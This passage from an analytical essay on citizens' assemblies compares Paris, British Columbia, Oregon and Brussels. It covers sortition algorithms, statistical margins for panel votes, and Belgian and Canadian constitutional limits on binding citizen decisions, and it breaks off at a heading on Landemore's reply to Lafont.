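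The assembly's second group of members, who worked from July 2023 to June 2024, produced one text of each kind. The *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (Ville de Paris, 2025) explains that the members chose the subject of the resolution, streets converted into gardens, while the executive asked them to work on homelessness. The text on homelessness had the greater legal force. The next group chose its subject from four that the city offered.

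The working group on homelessness began with 43 recommendations. According to DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law*, the group's members went through them one at a time with politicians and officials, asking what was possible and how soon. They argued, sometimes tensely, about which measures to include, merge or discard, and agreed on the wording "down to the comma". The resulting bill had 20 measures. The full assembly debated, amended and unanimously approved it, and two members presented it to the council and its committees. Bürgerrat's *Paris City Council adopts citizens' proposal* also reports exchanges with all the political parties. The council adopted the bill in July 2024.

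The councillors could have amended or rejected the bill, like any other local bill, but the city had already raised its objections by then. Ostbelgien's politicians reject or change recommendations in public after an assembly has finished, whereas in Paris much of this filtering took place while the citizens were still drafting. The council adopted all 20 measures, but this does not show that Paris is more responsive than Ostbelgien, because a recommendation that officials considered impossible would probably not have reached the vote.

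Chwalisz, in *From Recommendations to Implementation*, calls the vote the first time a major political body directly passed legislation written by a citizens' assembly. "Written by" overstates the citizens' role, since she also praises the joint drafting with politicians and civil servants. Still, the citizens gained more than a duty to respond provides, because their text became a decision of the council and the city has since had to account for each measure in it.

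### What Paris has carried out

When the council adopted the bill, the city also promised the assembly's members a *droit de suite*, a right to regular public reports on what happened to their measures. The first report appeared in July 2025. The examples below show how closely its entries match what the citizens asked for.

| Measure in the bill | What the city reported after a year |
|---|---|
| Plan at least 3,000 new places in shelters | Several new sites, including two for about 130 people in all; no running total |
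| Set up a committee in every district to follow the cases of people living on the street | In place since September 2024; plans for more than 200 cases by the end of that year |
| Follow young people who leave care from age 17 to 25 | A short study based on files and on interviews a few months after they leave |
| Consider a new financial benefit | Grants of up to 500 euros from an existing fund for young people |
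| Strengthen legal help with residence papers | Nine more advice services in 2025, making 46 |
| Launch a large campaign to persuade owners to let homes through a city scheme | An action plan and a survey of 422 owners |

The district committees are the clearest result, although the city set them up so soon after the vote that it may already have been planning them. Other entries in the city's report describe policies that began before the vote. Homeless people have been able to go to any of the city's three reception centres since April 2024, three months before the council voted, and in 2022 the city began testing its new services for people who need help claiming benefits. Progress is hardest to judge on the 3,000 shelter places, probably one of the most expensive measures in the bill. Ville de Paris wrote the report about its own performance, so the report's descriptions of what the city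 has done are more useful than its general claims of ambition.

The resolution on garden streets has also had an effect, although it was only a wish. The city included garden streets in its biodiversity plan in March 2025 and named several streets that now qualify. The citizens wanted at least half of each street's surface to be open soil or otherwise permeable. The city says it will work towards that share, but cites underground pipes, bus routes and fire engine access as obstacles.

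In 2025 the assembly's third group of members put forward another bill with 20 measures, this time on local democracy. One measure would let residents suggest questions for the city's local votes. The executive would still choose the question, but would have to explain its choice publicly.

A similar right has only been proposed at national level. A bill published by the Assemblée nationale would let French citizens' conventions introduce bills in parliament. After the first chamber voted, the convention would have two months to give its opinion on the text. Paris has no such stage, so its assembly relies on the progress reports to find out whether the city has changed a measure's meaning.

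### British Columbia: a proposal that 57.7 per cent supported

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia had a citizens' assembly examine how the province elected its legislature. It used first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its only seat. According to the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, the members studied and debated for almost ten months, held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. They presented their final report to the government on 10 December 2004, according to Ratner in *The BC Citizens' Assembly*.

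They recommended BC-STV, a form of the single transferable vote. Each district would elect several members, and voters would rank the candidates. If a voter's first choice had no chance of winning, or had more votes than needed to win, some or all of that vote would pass to the next choice. The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Final Report* argued that each party's share of the seats would reflect its share of the vote, and that voters could choose between candidates of the same party.

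The proposal went to a referendum on 17 May 2005, the day of the provincial election. The ballot paper asked whether the province should change to BC-STV "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform". Voters were deciding on the assembly's own choice, not a version the legislature had amended. The government had promised to introduce legislation in time for the 2009 election if voters approved the change.

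Approval, however, required 60 per cent of the vote and majorities in at least 60 per cent of the electoral districts. BC-STV won majorities in 77 of the 79 districts but only about 57.7 per cent of the vote, so it failed, though it would have passed under an ordinary majority rule.

Participedia describes the referendum as legally binding on the government, but the province had legislated that no result below 60 per cent would bind it. The government could still have asked the legislature to adopt BC-STV after the 57.7 per cent vote, but it decided to hold a second referendum. Policy Options' *BC electoral reform* (2005) reported in October that this would take place in November 2008.

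The second vote took place in 2009. This time the government provided more public money for information campaigns and chose who would lead the yes and no sides. Voters rejected BC-STV. Another attempt to change the electoral system failed in 2018, and the province has kept first past the post.

The assembly had more freedom than the participants in Mongolia's polls or the members of Ostbelgien's assemblies, because politicians could not alter its proposal before the public voted on it. But politicians set the threshold for passing it, and they had won their seats under the electoral system that the assembly wanted to replace. There are reasonable arguments for requiring broad support for such a change, but a law that gives citizens the right to call a referendum has to fix the threshold in advance, preferably before anyone knows what the citizens will propose. Otherwise a government that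 dislikes a proposal can raise the threshold until the proposal is likely to fail.

The assembly's temporary status also mattered, because its work ended with its report and it could not revise the proposal or answer new objections in the four years between the two referendums. A permanent body such as Ostbelgien's Citizens' Council could at least have monitored what the government did with the result of the first vote.

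### Oregon: a citizens' statement in the voters' pamphlet

Citizens in the US state of Oregon can propose laws and constitutional amendments by petition, and the whole electorate votes on them. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, a small panel studies one of these measures and explains it to the other voters. The panel writes for the people who will decide, whereas a deliberative poll in Mongolia informs parliament.

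The Oregon Legislature's *Initiative and Referendum* (2023) describes the review rules, which date from 2011. A commission selects one or more measures for each general election, based partly on their cost and whether they would amend the state constitution. It then chooses 18 to 24 voters for each panel from a random sample, balancing them by place of residence, party, voting history and age. Only measures that citizens have proposed by petition qualify for review, not those the legislature refers to voters.

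Each panel normally meets for three to five consecutive days, and for at least 24 hours in total. The people who launched the petition name two advocates, and the commission names two opponents. Both sides get equal time unless a majority of the panel decides otherwise.

The panel can write several statements of up to 250 words each. One gives the case for the measure and another the case against it. If the members are unanimous, the sentence "No panelist took this position" can replace the missing case. A third statement summarises the panel's key findings and may include how many members agreed with them. The panel can also describe further policy considerations if three-quarters of its members support doing so. The advocates and opponents can comment on the drafts, and the panel decides whether to change anything.

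The state then prints the statements in the official voters' pamphlet, where they must look different from other arguments. A notice beside them identifies them as the panel's opinions, not the state's. The measure stays on the ballot whatever the panel writes, so the panel can only persuade voters. However, its statements have an official place in the pamphlet, and its members have questioned both sides.

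People who took part in earlier reviews largely run the system. Six of the commission's 11 members are former panellists and two are former moderators. Other panellists and moderators select these eight, and the governor appoints the remaining three on the recommendation of party leaders in the state senate. Politicians therefore have much less influence over the commission than over Mongolia's Deliberative Council.

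After each election, moderators and panellists must also evaluate the procedure and publish their findings. They can judge whether a panel heard both sides fairly, but they cannot tell from their own experience whether its statements improved other voters' knowledge or changed their votes. To find out, researchers would have to show the statements to some voters but not others and compare the two groups, which the statute does not require.

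### When Oregon's money runs out

The Oregon commission must select at least one measure for each general election, but only if it has enough money. Four months before the election, it must determine whether its account contains enough to carry out its duties. If not, the commission cannot convene panels or submit statements that year, and voters receive the pamphlet without any citizens' statements.

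The sections of the law on the review do not guarantee it any state funding. The commission can accept public money and private donations, but not donations from political committees or from the treasuries of companies and unions. These bans stop a company from paying for a review of a measure that would affect its profits. They also exclude many of the organisations most willing to spend on ballot measures, so the commission depends on the legislature, foundations and individual donors. It must publish the name of anyone who gives more than 100 dollars in a year.

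The amounts are small for a US state. The Citizens' Initiative Review Commission's *Commission Budget* sets a limit of $243,250 for July 2017 to June 2019. That had to cover the staff and any panels, including panellists' pay and travel and the printing of their statements. A legislature that doesn't want the reviews can provide no money for them, without holding a public vote on abolishing them.

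Some legislators have also proposed abolishing the commission. A 2023 bill in the Oregon Legislature would have done so and repealed every section on the review, as part of a wider change to the rules on ballot measures. Oregon Statutes' *Citizens' Initiative Review Commission; members; term of office; rules* (2026) shows that the section creating the commission was still in the state code that year. This does not mean that reviews are still held, because the law provides for elections without any.

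### Brussels: citizens and legislators vote separately

In December 2019 the Brussels regional parliament and the French-speaking Brussels Parliament changed their rules so that randomly chosen citizens could join their members in "deliberative committees". The French-speaking parliament deals with certain matters for the city's French-speaking institutions. Article 42ter of its rules (Parlement francophone bruxellois, *Règlement du Parlement*, 2024) normally provides for 36 citizens, compared with 45 in the regional parliament. The 36 citizens sit with the members of the permanent committee responsible for the subject.

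Residents aged 16 or over can propose a subject. Parliament publishes a proposal once it has 100 supporters, and the proposal becomes eligible for a committee once it has 1,000 signatures. Parliament can still decline to set up a committee, but it must give detailed reasons for choosing some proposals over others. It cannot set up a committee in the nine months before an election.

Citizens and politicians first hear evidence together and then draft recommendations in small groups. At least 24 citizens must be present for a committee to begin its work. At the end, the committee votes twice on each recommendation:

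1. The citizens vote in secret. Their vote is only advisory.
2. The members of parliament vote in public. A recommendation passes if an absolute majority of them support it.

The politicians vote after the citizens and under their own names, which puts some pressure on them. The citizens vote by secret ballot, so they can disagree with a politician who has worked beside them for several days. But a recommendation fails if most of the politicians oppose it, even if all 36 citizens support it.

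In that case, politicians who voted against the citizens' majority, or abstained, are invited under the rules to explain why. This is weaker than Ostbelgien's duty to give reasons, and the follow-up is also narrower. The final report lists both adopted and rejected recommendations, but the permanent committee has to report back only on those the politicians adopted. Politicians in Brussels can therefore remove a recommendation before the formal response begins.

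Mixed committees have an advantage over assemblies that work alone. Politicians in a Brussels committee can tell citizens during drafting that a proposal is outside parliament's powers. Nobody did this for Ostbelgien's first assembly. But politicians could also talk citizens out of ideas that are lawful but inconvenient, and outsiders would struggle to notice because the small groups normally meet in private.

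The French-speaking parliament (Parlement francophone bruxellois) has considered giving the two groups more equal votes. In October 2022 two lawyers briefed its officials on the unequal voting rules. In their note, published as Picard and Van Vyve (2023), they explain that the regional parliament has the same arrangement. In June 2023 the French-speaking parliament held a hearing on whether the constitution would allow citizens a deciding vote. The September 2024 edition of its rules still gives them only an advisory vote.

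### How a new majority could end each arrangement

The table compares who controls each stage.

| | Who starts the process | Who decides | What happens after a "no" | How a new majority could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris citizens' bill | The assembly, on a subject that it chooses or that the city refers to it | The city council | The bill fails | Amend the council's framework decision and rules |
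| British Columbia referendum | The provincial government | Voters, with a 60 per cent threshold | The old system stays; the government may ask again | No need: the assembly was temporary |
| Oregon voter statement | A commission made up mostly of former panellists and moderators | Voters | A critical statement does not remove the measure from the ballot | Repeal the statute or leave the commission without money |
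| Brussels mixed committee | Parliament, sometimes after a petition | Members of parliament | The recommendation fails, and members are invited to explain their vote | Change parliament's rules or convene no committees |

In all four places, elected politicians can end the process or avoid repeating it. Oregon's review has the firmest legal basis, because only a new state law can repeal it, but the existing law provides no money for the panels. The Paris assembly has less legal protection, because a city council created it by its own decision and can abolish it the same way. Parisians elected a new council in March 2026, so the current councillors may not be the ones who made the promises on homelessness.

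According to the award application in OIDP's *Fiche de candidature*, Magali Plovie proposed the Brussels committees without success in 2017, when she was an opposition member of the regional parliament. The idea advanced after she became president of the French-speaking parliament and a more sympathetic coalition took office. A hostile majority could stop the committees without changing the rules, by not convening any.

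## Who is selected, how many, and what majority counts

In Ostbelgien, Paris and Brussels, elected politicians vote after the citizens, which limits the damage an unrepresentative group can do. If a law gave the citizens' vote legal effect, the outcome would depend on which people the lottery picked, how many it picked and how large a majority they needed. Here, "panel" means the group finally chosen for any kind of citizens' body.

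### What quotas repair

In the usual two-stage lottery, only 2 to 5 per cent of the people invited typically volunteer for the second draw, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), although a larger share volunteered in Ostbelgien's first draw. In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers of a national assembly have to decide which towns to contact and how many invitations to allocate to each. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) proposes, among other rules, that among the towns contacted, a larger one should get at least as many invitations as a smaller one.

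People who accept an invitation differ from those who don't. University graduates, for instance, tend to be over-represented among those who accept. Organisers correct for this with quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of members with a given characteristic, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

Suppose a town wants a panel of 25 people and has 200 volunteers, most of them over 45. The age quotas in the table come from an example in *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), and the volunteer numbers are invented.

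| Age | Volunteers | Average seats without quotas | Seats with quotas | Each volunteer's chance with quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20 | 2.5 | 6 | 30% |
| 30–44 | 40 | 5 | 8 | 20% |
| 45–64 | 80 | 10 | 7 | 9% |
| 65 and over | 60 | 7.5 | 4 | 7% |

The quotas correct the age imbalance by giving the youngest volunteers more than four times the oldest volunteers' chance of selection. But if 40 per cent of the town's residents followed politics closely, compared with 80 per cent of the volunteers in every age group, about 20 of the 25 members would follow politics closely with or without the age quotas. A representative panel would have 10 such members.

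A quota on people's views about an issue can make a panel more representative of those views than demographic quotas do. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) drew panels of 40 from 1,151 British survey respondents and compared each panel's level of concern about climate change with that of all the respondents. On average, panels drawn without quotas would have needed almost four of their 40 members replaced by people with a different level of concern to match the whole group. Quotas on seven demographic characteristics did not reduce this number, and adding a quota on political party barely did. A quota on climate concern reduced it to between one and two.

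These panels came from people who had already answered a survey, so the test measures differences due to chance, not the bias that arises when most people refuse an invitation. That bias is harder to correct because quotas can only select from people who volunteered. Climate Assembly UK had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats in 2020, but *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) reports that too few of them were "not at all concerned" about the climate to fill that group's proportional share of seats.

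Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) note in *Federated Assemblies* that the choice of characteristics for the quotas is sometimes controversial and creates opportunities for manipulation. An organiser who wanted a sympathetic panel could leave out the quota on opinions about the subject and still meet every other quota. A law can make this harder by naming the characteristics or by requiring the organisers to publish them before they send the invitations.

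### How an algorithm draws the panel

If quotas cover only one category, such as age, the organisers can draw separately from each group. When there are quotas for age, gender and education, a young woman without a degree counts towards three of them, and the organisers need a computer to find a combination of people that meets every quota. Older selection software added members one at a time and avoided people who seemed likely to cause a quota violation later. It usually found a valid panel but gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat.

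Flanigan and colleagues developed an algorithm called LEXIMIN to make volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. It first makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It builds a collection of panels that meet the quotas, adding the panel that would most improve the result until no further panel helps, and calculates the probability with which each should be drawn. The organisers then draw one panel at random using those probabilities.

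One real panel had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4 per cent each. The older program gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 per cent or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 per cent. Across ten real panels, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26 and 65 per cent of an equal chance.

LEXIMIN guarantees fairness only among volunteers. It can't select people who didn't respond to the invitation, and it doesn't make the panel representative on traits the quotas leave out.

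The final draw can take place in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 valid panels, numbered 000 to 999, and used lottery machines to draw the three digits of the winning panel's number. Volunteers could check how many of the 1,000 panels included them. A public draw is a useful safeguard for a legally binding process because outsiders can confirm that nobody picked the members after seeing their names.

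LEXIMIN chooses from only a small fraction of the possible panels, so certain volunteers may almost always or never be selected together, even if their individual chances are equal. De Azevedo and Gölz developed an alternative, MAXENTROPY, that gives every valid panel the same probability, which is equivalent to drawing panels at random until one meets every quota. MAXENTROPY worked on 78 of 86 real lotteries and produced more varied combinations of characteristics than LEXIMIN, but it gave the volunteers least likely to be selected a lower chance.

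### Volunteers who misreport and members who drop out

Volunteers usually report their own characteristics, and under LEXIMIN they can improve their chances of selection by lying. LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest, so a volunteer who claims a rare combination of characteristics that the quotas require can become certain of a seat. Keeping the highest chance as low as possible limits the gain from lying but leaves many honest volunteers with no chance of selection.

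Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks. In its standard form, it minimises the sum of two ratios:

highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

The first ratio grows if anyone's chance is very high, and the second if anyone's is very low. In seven of nine real datasets, the highest and lowest chances under Goldilocks were both within 10 per cent of the best possible. But four of the nine had quotas so tight that at least one volunteer was certain of a seat under any algorithm. Inviting more people also reduces the gain from lying under Goldilocks, but it did not help in tests of an algorithm similar to LEXIMIN.

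Organisers have told Baharav and Flanigan that people who lie usually act alone, claim to belong to marginalised groups and choose characteristics that are hard to check. Quotas on opinions are vulnerable to such lies because, although an identity card shows a volunteer's age, no document shows whether someone is indifferent to politics or undecided about a proposal. A campaigner could claim to be undecided to fill a quota that few honest volunteers fit. Quotas on opinions are the best way to correct an imbalance in opinions, but they are also the easiest to abuse. A deliberative poll has some protection because interviewers record people's opinions before inviting them. In Mongolia in 2017, 85 per cent of those invited attended, which left less room for self-selection at that stage.

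A panel that is balanced when it is drawn may become unbalanced as members drop out. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined records from 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at higher rates. Organisers therefore keep alternates ready, but must choose them before knowing who will leave. Some select a complete second panel, which is expensive.

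Assos and colleagues' algorithm uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out, then simulates several hundred sets of departures. It picks the alternates who could best restore the quotas across all the simulations. When the estimated probabilities were correct, a pool of alternates half the size of the panel worked as well as choosing replacements from all the remaining volunteers after the departures. On the actual departures from three American assemblies, a version that assumed equal dropout rates did better than the full method in two. The data on past dropouts were poor, so organisers who want to use the full method should first keep better records. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) instead describes how to select a panel that will stay balanced even if some members leave.

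Alternates help less when members leave halfway through, because newcomers have missed the earlier evidence. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a long-running panel whose organisers recruited seven replacements between meetings and briefed them for a day. They used targeted market research instead of a lottery to find people with the missing characteristics. That is reasonable for an advisory panel, but if the panel's vote were binding, whoever chose the replacements could change the result.

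A group that makes up 2 per cent of the population can expect only about half a seat on a council of 24. A permanent body has an advantage here because it selects a series of panels, and small groups can have seats on some of them. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) examines how organisers could arrange this while still giving large groups their share of every panel.

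### How much a panel can differ from the public by chance

Even a perfectly honest lottery can produce a panel that disagrees with the public. For a random sample, the usual margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share of the public in favour and n is the number of people in the sample. About 95 samples in 100 fall within this margin of the true share. The margin is largest when opinion is evenly divided, at p = 0.5. It is then about ±20 percentage points for 24 people, ±10 for 100 and ±4 for 669, the number who took part in Mongolia's 2017 poll. If 12 members of a 24-person council favour a proposal, public support could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. To halve the margin, the organisers need four times as many people.

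The formula assumes a random sample of the population, but a panel of volunteers isn't one. It accounts only for sampling error, not for the bias that arises because some people tend to refuse invitations. A larger panel reduces the sampling error but not this bias.

### What happens if 60 per cent must approve

Suppose 55 per cent of the public would favour a proposal after deliberating on it, and the law requires 60 per cent of the panel to approve. The proposal should fail, since public support is below the threshold. But a panel of 24 can approve it with 15 votes, and about 30 per cent of such panels would do so by chance. The proposal would pass in about 18 per cent of panels of 100 and 0.5 per cent of panels of 669.

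Small panels can also reject a proposal that ought to pass. If 65 per cent of the public would favour the proposal, it fails in 31 per cent of panels of 24, about one in eight panels of 100 and fewer than one in 200 panels of 669.

A higher threshold does not solve the problem for a small panel. The law would have to require 18 of the 24 votes, or 75 per cent, to reduce the chance of wrongly approving the first proposal from 30 per cent to below 5 per cent. A proposal with the support of 70 per cent of the public would then fail about six times in ten. Such a rule would no longer measure whether 60 per cent of the public agreed, though supporters of the existing policy might welcome it.

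Large panels are reliable only if the people who take part resemble those who don't. Suppose again that 55 per cent of the public would favour the proposal, but 60 per cent of those who accept invitations would. A panel of 669 would then wrongly approve it about half the time, instead of once in 200. A bias of five points is small compared with the imbalances organisers find among volunteers, so a law that sets an exact threshold also needs a way to check who refused to take part.

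The law also has to specify the base for the percentage, such as all members or only votes cast. If 55 members of a panel of 100 vote in favour, 35 vote against and 10 abstain, the proposal has the support of 55 per cent of members but 61 per cent of votes cast. It would meet a 60 per cent threshold only if abstentions were excluded.

These calculations explain why a small council suits agenda-setting. Ostbelgien's 24 Council members choose among several subjects that might all deserve an assembly. An unusual choice does little harm, because other people write the recommendations and the Council can choose differently next time. The members can also discuss the wording of a question around one table, which 669 people cannot do. A final yes-or-no verdict needs a large sample because no later stage can correct for an unrepresentative one. A law can have a small council frame the question and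 a large panel answer it.

### Why several panels are better than one

The calculations so far treat each vote as independent. But panel members influence one another, hear the same experts, read the same briefing papers and may follow the same persuasive speaker. If this makes their votes even slightly more alike, a large panel provides less information than the same number of independent votes would.

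Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, r, which is 0 if members vote independently and 1 if they all vote the same way. If every pair of members has the same correlation, the margin of error becomes

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n × (1 + (n−1)r))

With a correlation of only 0.01, the margin of error for 669 people rises from about ±4 points to more than ±10, and no panel, however large, could get it much below ±10. A secret ballot reduces the pressure to conform when people vote, but it can't undo the effect of what everyone heard beforehand.

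A single panel's result doesn't show how strong this influence was. An authority could investigate by drawing several panels at the same time and having them deliberate separately on the same proposal. Suppose there are five panels of 100 and public support is 55 per cent. If the panels differed only by chance in who was drawn, their results would typically be about 5 points from 55, so results of 50, 53, 55, 58 and 61 per cent would be unsurprising. Results of 38, 47, 56, 64 and 75 per cent would be almost three times as spread out as expected from chance. That would suggest that something inside the panels, such as a moderator or a dominant member, had changed the outcome. With five panels, the authority could reliably detect only large effects.

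Panels that receive the same slanted briefing may all agree and still be wrong. To detect this, the authority would have to vary the briefing too, for example by having separate teams prepare the papers and choose the experts. It could also survey a random sample of people who don't deliberate, asking them the same questions at the start and end, to see whether public opinion had changed for other reasons.

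The law would have to set in advance how to combine the panels' results. Suppose again that members vote independently, 55 per cent of the public is in favour and the threshold is 60 per cent. The proposal would wrongly pass about 1.4 per cent of the time if all 500 votes were added up, and about 4.5 per cent of the time if three of the five panels had to reach 60 per cent. Adding up the votes is therefore more accurate when members vote independently, but it can hide serious disagreement between panels. A law could count all the votes together and order a new round of deliberation if the panels' results differed by more than a set amount.

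## Whether a body chosen by lot can be given the final decision

Even if several large panels agreed by a wide margin, they might still have no right to decide for everyone else. A constitution may reserve lawmaking for elected politicians, as Belgium's does. An amendment could change that, but some philosophers would still object because the rest of the population did not choose the panel's members and cannot remove them.

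### What the Belgian constitution allows

Under Article 33 of the Belgian constitution, public authorities may exercise power only in the way the constitution lays down, and the constitution gives parliament and the government control of every stage of lawmaking. Clarenne concludes that an ordinary law cannot give people chosen by lot a binding right to introduce, amend or vote on a bill. An assembly also cannot tell members of parliament how to vote, because lawyers read Article 42 as a ban on binding instructions to members from the people they represent.

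The problem with giving Belgian citizens' assemblies the final decision is that no article of the constitution provides for them, not that their members are drawn by lot. Jurors are also drawn by lot, but they can decide whether defendants in the most serious criminal cases are guilty because Article 150 provides for juries.

The sponsors of Ostbelgien's decree avoided asking for the opinion of the Council of State, which has long been wary of public participation in lawmaking. In 1985 the Council objected even to advisory votes by the whole electorate, calling their advisory status "artificial or even purely fictitious" because members of parliament would feel bound by the will of the people. Clarenne doubts that this reasoning applies to a citizens' assembly, which is only a sample of the population and writes a list of proposals instead of answering one question. If he is right, an assembly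 is more open to legal challenge the more it claims to speak for everyone. A national deliberative poll might then be harder to defend as mere advice, since its organisers present the result as the informed opinion of the whole public.

In December 2020 the Council of State examined a Walloon draft modelled on Ostbelgien's decree. In its view, the draft did not create a new way of exercising public power, because the assemblies would have no real power to decide and the Walloon parliament would not have to debate their recommendations. In July 2022 it applied the same reasoning to a federal bill, and noted that the Chamber of Representatives would not even have to set up a panel.

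Ostbelgien's assemblies have no power to decide either, but its parliament must debate and answer their recommendations. These duties affect how parliament handles the advice, but it can still decide as it likes. Clarenne finds them defensible because they barely interfere with parliament's other work. But the opinions of 2020 and 2022 suggest that the Council of State might disagree, so he recommends settling the matter by amending the constitution. The federal parliament listed the relevant article for revision in 2019, but the government left it off its own list.

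The Council of State has also questioned whether such duties belong in a decree. It considers a duty to debate and vote on an assembly's conclusions a substantial change to how a parliament works, and the German-speaking Community may not have the power to make that change by decree. Brussels and Wallonia put their duties in their parliaments' rules of procedure, which is constitutionally safer. But the Council describes a duty in such rules as an order that a parliament gives itself and still controls, and the rules cannot give rights to people outside parliament. Outsiders might be able to enforce a duty set by decree, so a Belgian parliament probably has to choose between that possibility and constitutional safety.

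Giving an assembly more power could also limit who can serve on it. Article 8 of the constitution in principle reserves political rights for Belgians. The Council of State decided in 2022 that taking part in a federal panel was not a political right, because the panels would have so little power. By the same logic, a stronger assembly might have to exclude foreign residents, whom Ostbelgien allows to take part. Excluding them would make the assembly less representative of the population, even though its decisions would affect people more.

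### Similar limits in Canada and Mongolia

A comparable problem arose in Canada over votes by the whole electorate. In 1916 the province of Manitoba passed an act that let voters make and repeal laws directly. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, held the act invalid in 1919, mainly because a law could have taken effect without the consent of the lieutenant governor, the Crown's representative, whose office the province had no power to change. The judges also doubted, without deciding the point, whether a provincial legislature could create a new lawmaking body and give it the legislature's own powers. If a legislature could not give that power to the whole electorate, it is unlikely that it could give it to a panel of 100. British Columbia's referendum of 2005 avoided the difficulty because, after a successful vote, the government would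 have introduced a bill for the legislature to pass.

Mongolia's constitution is more explicit. Article 20 gives legislative power to the State Great Khural alone, so a statute that let poll participants enact or reject ordinary laws would contradict it. Requiring a poll has caused less trouble in Mongolia than the Council of State's reasoning would suggest. Critics such as Odonkhuu attacked the 2017 law's safeguards, not parliament's right to accept a duty to hold polls.

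### What a court could do if a deliberation were skipped or badly run

A court's options depend mainly on who made the final decision. If a minister issues a permit without a deliberation that a statute requires, a court can usually annul the permit, because ministers have to obey statutes. A parliament can change statutes, so if it passes a law without the required deliberation, judges in many countries will apply the newer law. They could annul it only if the duty to deliberate came from the constitution or another rule that an ordinary majority cannot override, and only if they had the power to review how parliament passes laws. Mongolia's Constitutional Court, for example, has had no power to review constitutional amendments since 2022.

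Before an authority decides, a court can order it to hold the deliberation, or can suspend the decision until it does. Afterwards, the court can annul the decision, but it may hesitate if, for example, a dam is already half built. A law can reduce this risk by making a permit void from the start unless a certificate shows that the deliberation took place, which gives builders and banks their own reason to check.

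It is harder to judge whether a deliberation was run badly than whether it took place at all. In 2014 the United Kingdom's Supreme Court ruled that the London borough of Haringey had consulted residents unlawfully about reducing help with their council tax, because its documents implied that there was no other way to make up for a cut in government funding. Although the residents won, the court did not order a new consultation.

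Judges can easily establish that a quorum was missing or that the organisers picked members without a lottery. They will find it much harder to decide whether a moderator steered the discussion or a briefing paper was slanted, and most will be reluctant to replace the organisers' judgment with their own. Legislators can help by replacing vague standards such as "balanced information" with ones a court can check, such as a rule that each side approves half of the experts. The natural remedy for a serious fault is a new deliberation with new members, because no judge can work out how the original members would have voted after a fair deliberation. Complaints about the draw or the briefing should have a deadline before the final vote. Otherwise, each side could wait for the result and sue only if it lost.

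The law must also settle who can complain. Clarenne argues that Ostbelgien's decree gives assembly members rights of their own, including the right to a reasoned opinion from parliament. A member might therefore have a case if parliament never gave that opinion, while a resident who was never drawn would have a weaker case. People whom the Citizens' Council excludes for a conflict of interest can appeal only to parliament's Presidium. Clarenne asks whether this is a new kind of dispute over political rights, which the constitution normally leaves to the courts. The arrangement matters little for an advisory assembly, but if the assembly's vote were binding, politicians would be deciding who could cast it.

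### Lafont's objection: resemblance is not authorization

Suppose a constitution allowed an assembly of 100 people to decide whether doctors may edit the genes of human embryos, and they voted 65 to 35 in favour. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont argues that such a decision would be undemocratic however well the assembly had deliberated.

Lafont's argument starts from the ideal that citizens govern themselves, which she thinks is compatible with delegating decisions. Voters may leave a technical matter they know nothing about to a representative if they have some reason to expect the representative to decide as they would if they studied it. A party's programme might give them one. Lafont calls deference without such a reason blind. Her example is a voter who chooses between candidates by tossing a coin.

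Lafont argues that people outside the assembly are in much the same position as this voter. A group that mirrors the public also mirrors its disagreements, so some members will share a given citizen's values and others will oppose them. Unless the vote is unanimous, she cannot tell from the resemblance whether the majority shares her values. Members may also change their minds as they deliberate, so she cannot rely on their earlier opinions. If she dislikes the result, she cannot vote them out, because their service has already ended.

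The public's advance agreement would not make the arrangement democratic. Lafont writes that a people that lets a dictator make all its decisions does not live in a democracy, even if it can withdraw its permission later. Even if assemblies tended to make better decisions than parliaments, citizens could accept the decision on embryos as their own only if they knew the reasons for it. Gene editing might be permissible because it is harmless, or because its benefits outweigh serious risks, and each reason has different implications for other medical decisions.

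Lafont goes too far when she claims that citizens have no more reason to identify with an assembly's majority than with its minority. Someone who doesn't know how she would have voted can reason that 65 out of 100 people drawn from the same public ended up in favour, so she probably would have too. Lafont accepts a similar argument in her reply to the political theorist Robert Goodin, where she agrees that people do not defer blindly if they follow the majority because majority rule gives them the best chance of getting their way.

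But this reasoning assumes a large panel with little self-selection. It is also no use to people who know they belong to a minority. Someone who believes that human life begins at conception can predict that she would have been among the 35. Lafont's objection is therefore strongest on questions that divide people by deeply held values, and weaker on new subjects on which few people have an opinion yet.

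Goodin also asks whether the institutions Lafont prefers require blind deference, since she defends constitutional courts, whose judges can overrule everyone else. Lafont answers that courts publish their reasons, which the losing side can use to reopen the debate, and she contrasts this with a decision by secret ballot. Deliberative polls also use confidential questionnaires, so a binding poll would give the losing side percentages but no official reasons to challenge. A citizens' assembly with binding power could at least publish a reasoned judgment, as courts do.

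### Landemore's reply: an equal chance to rule

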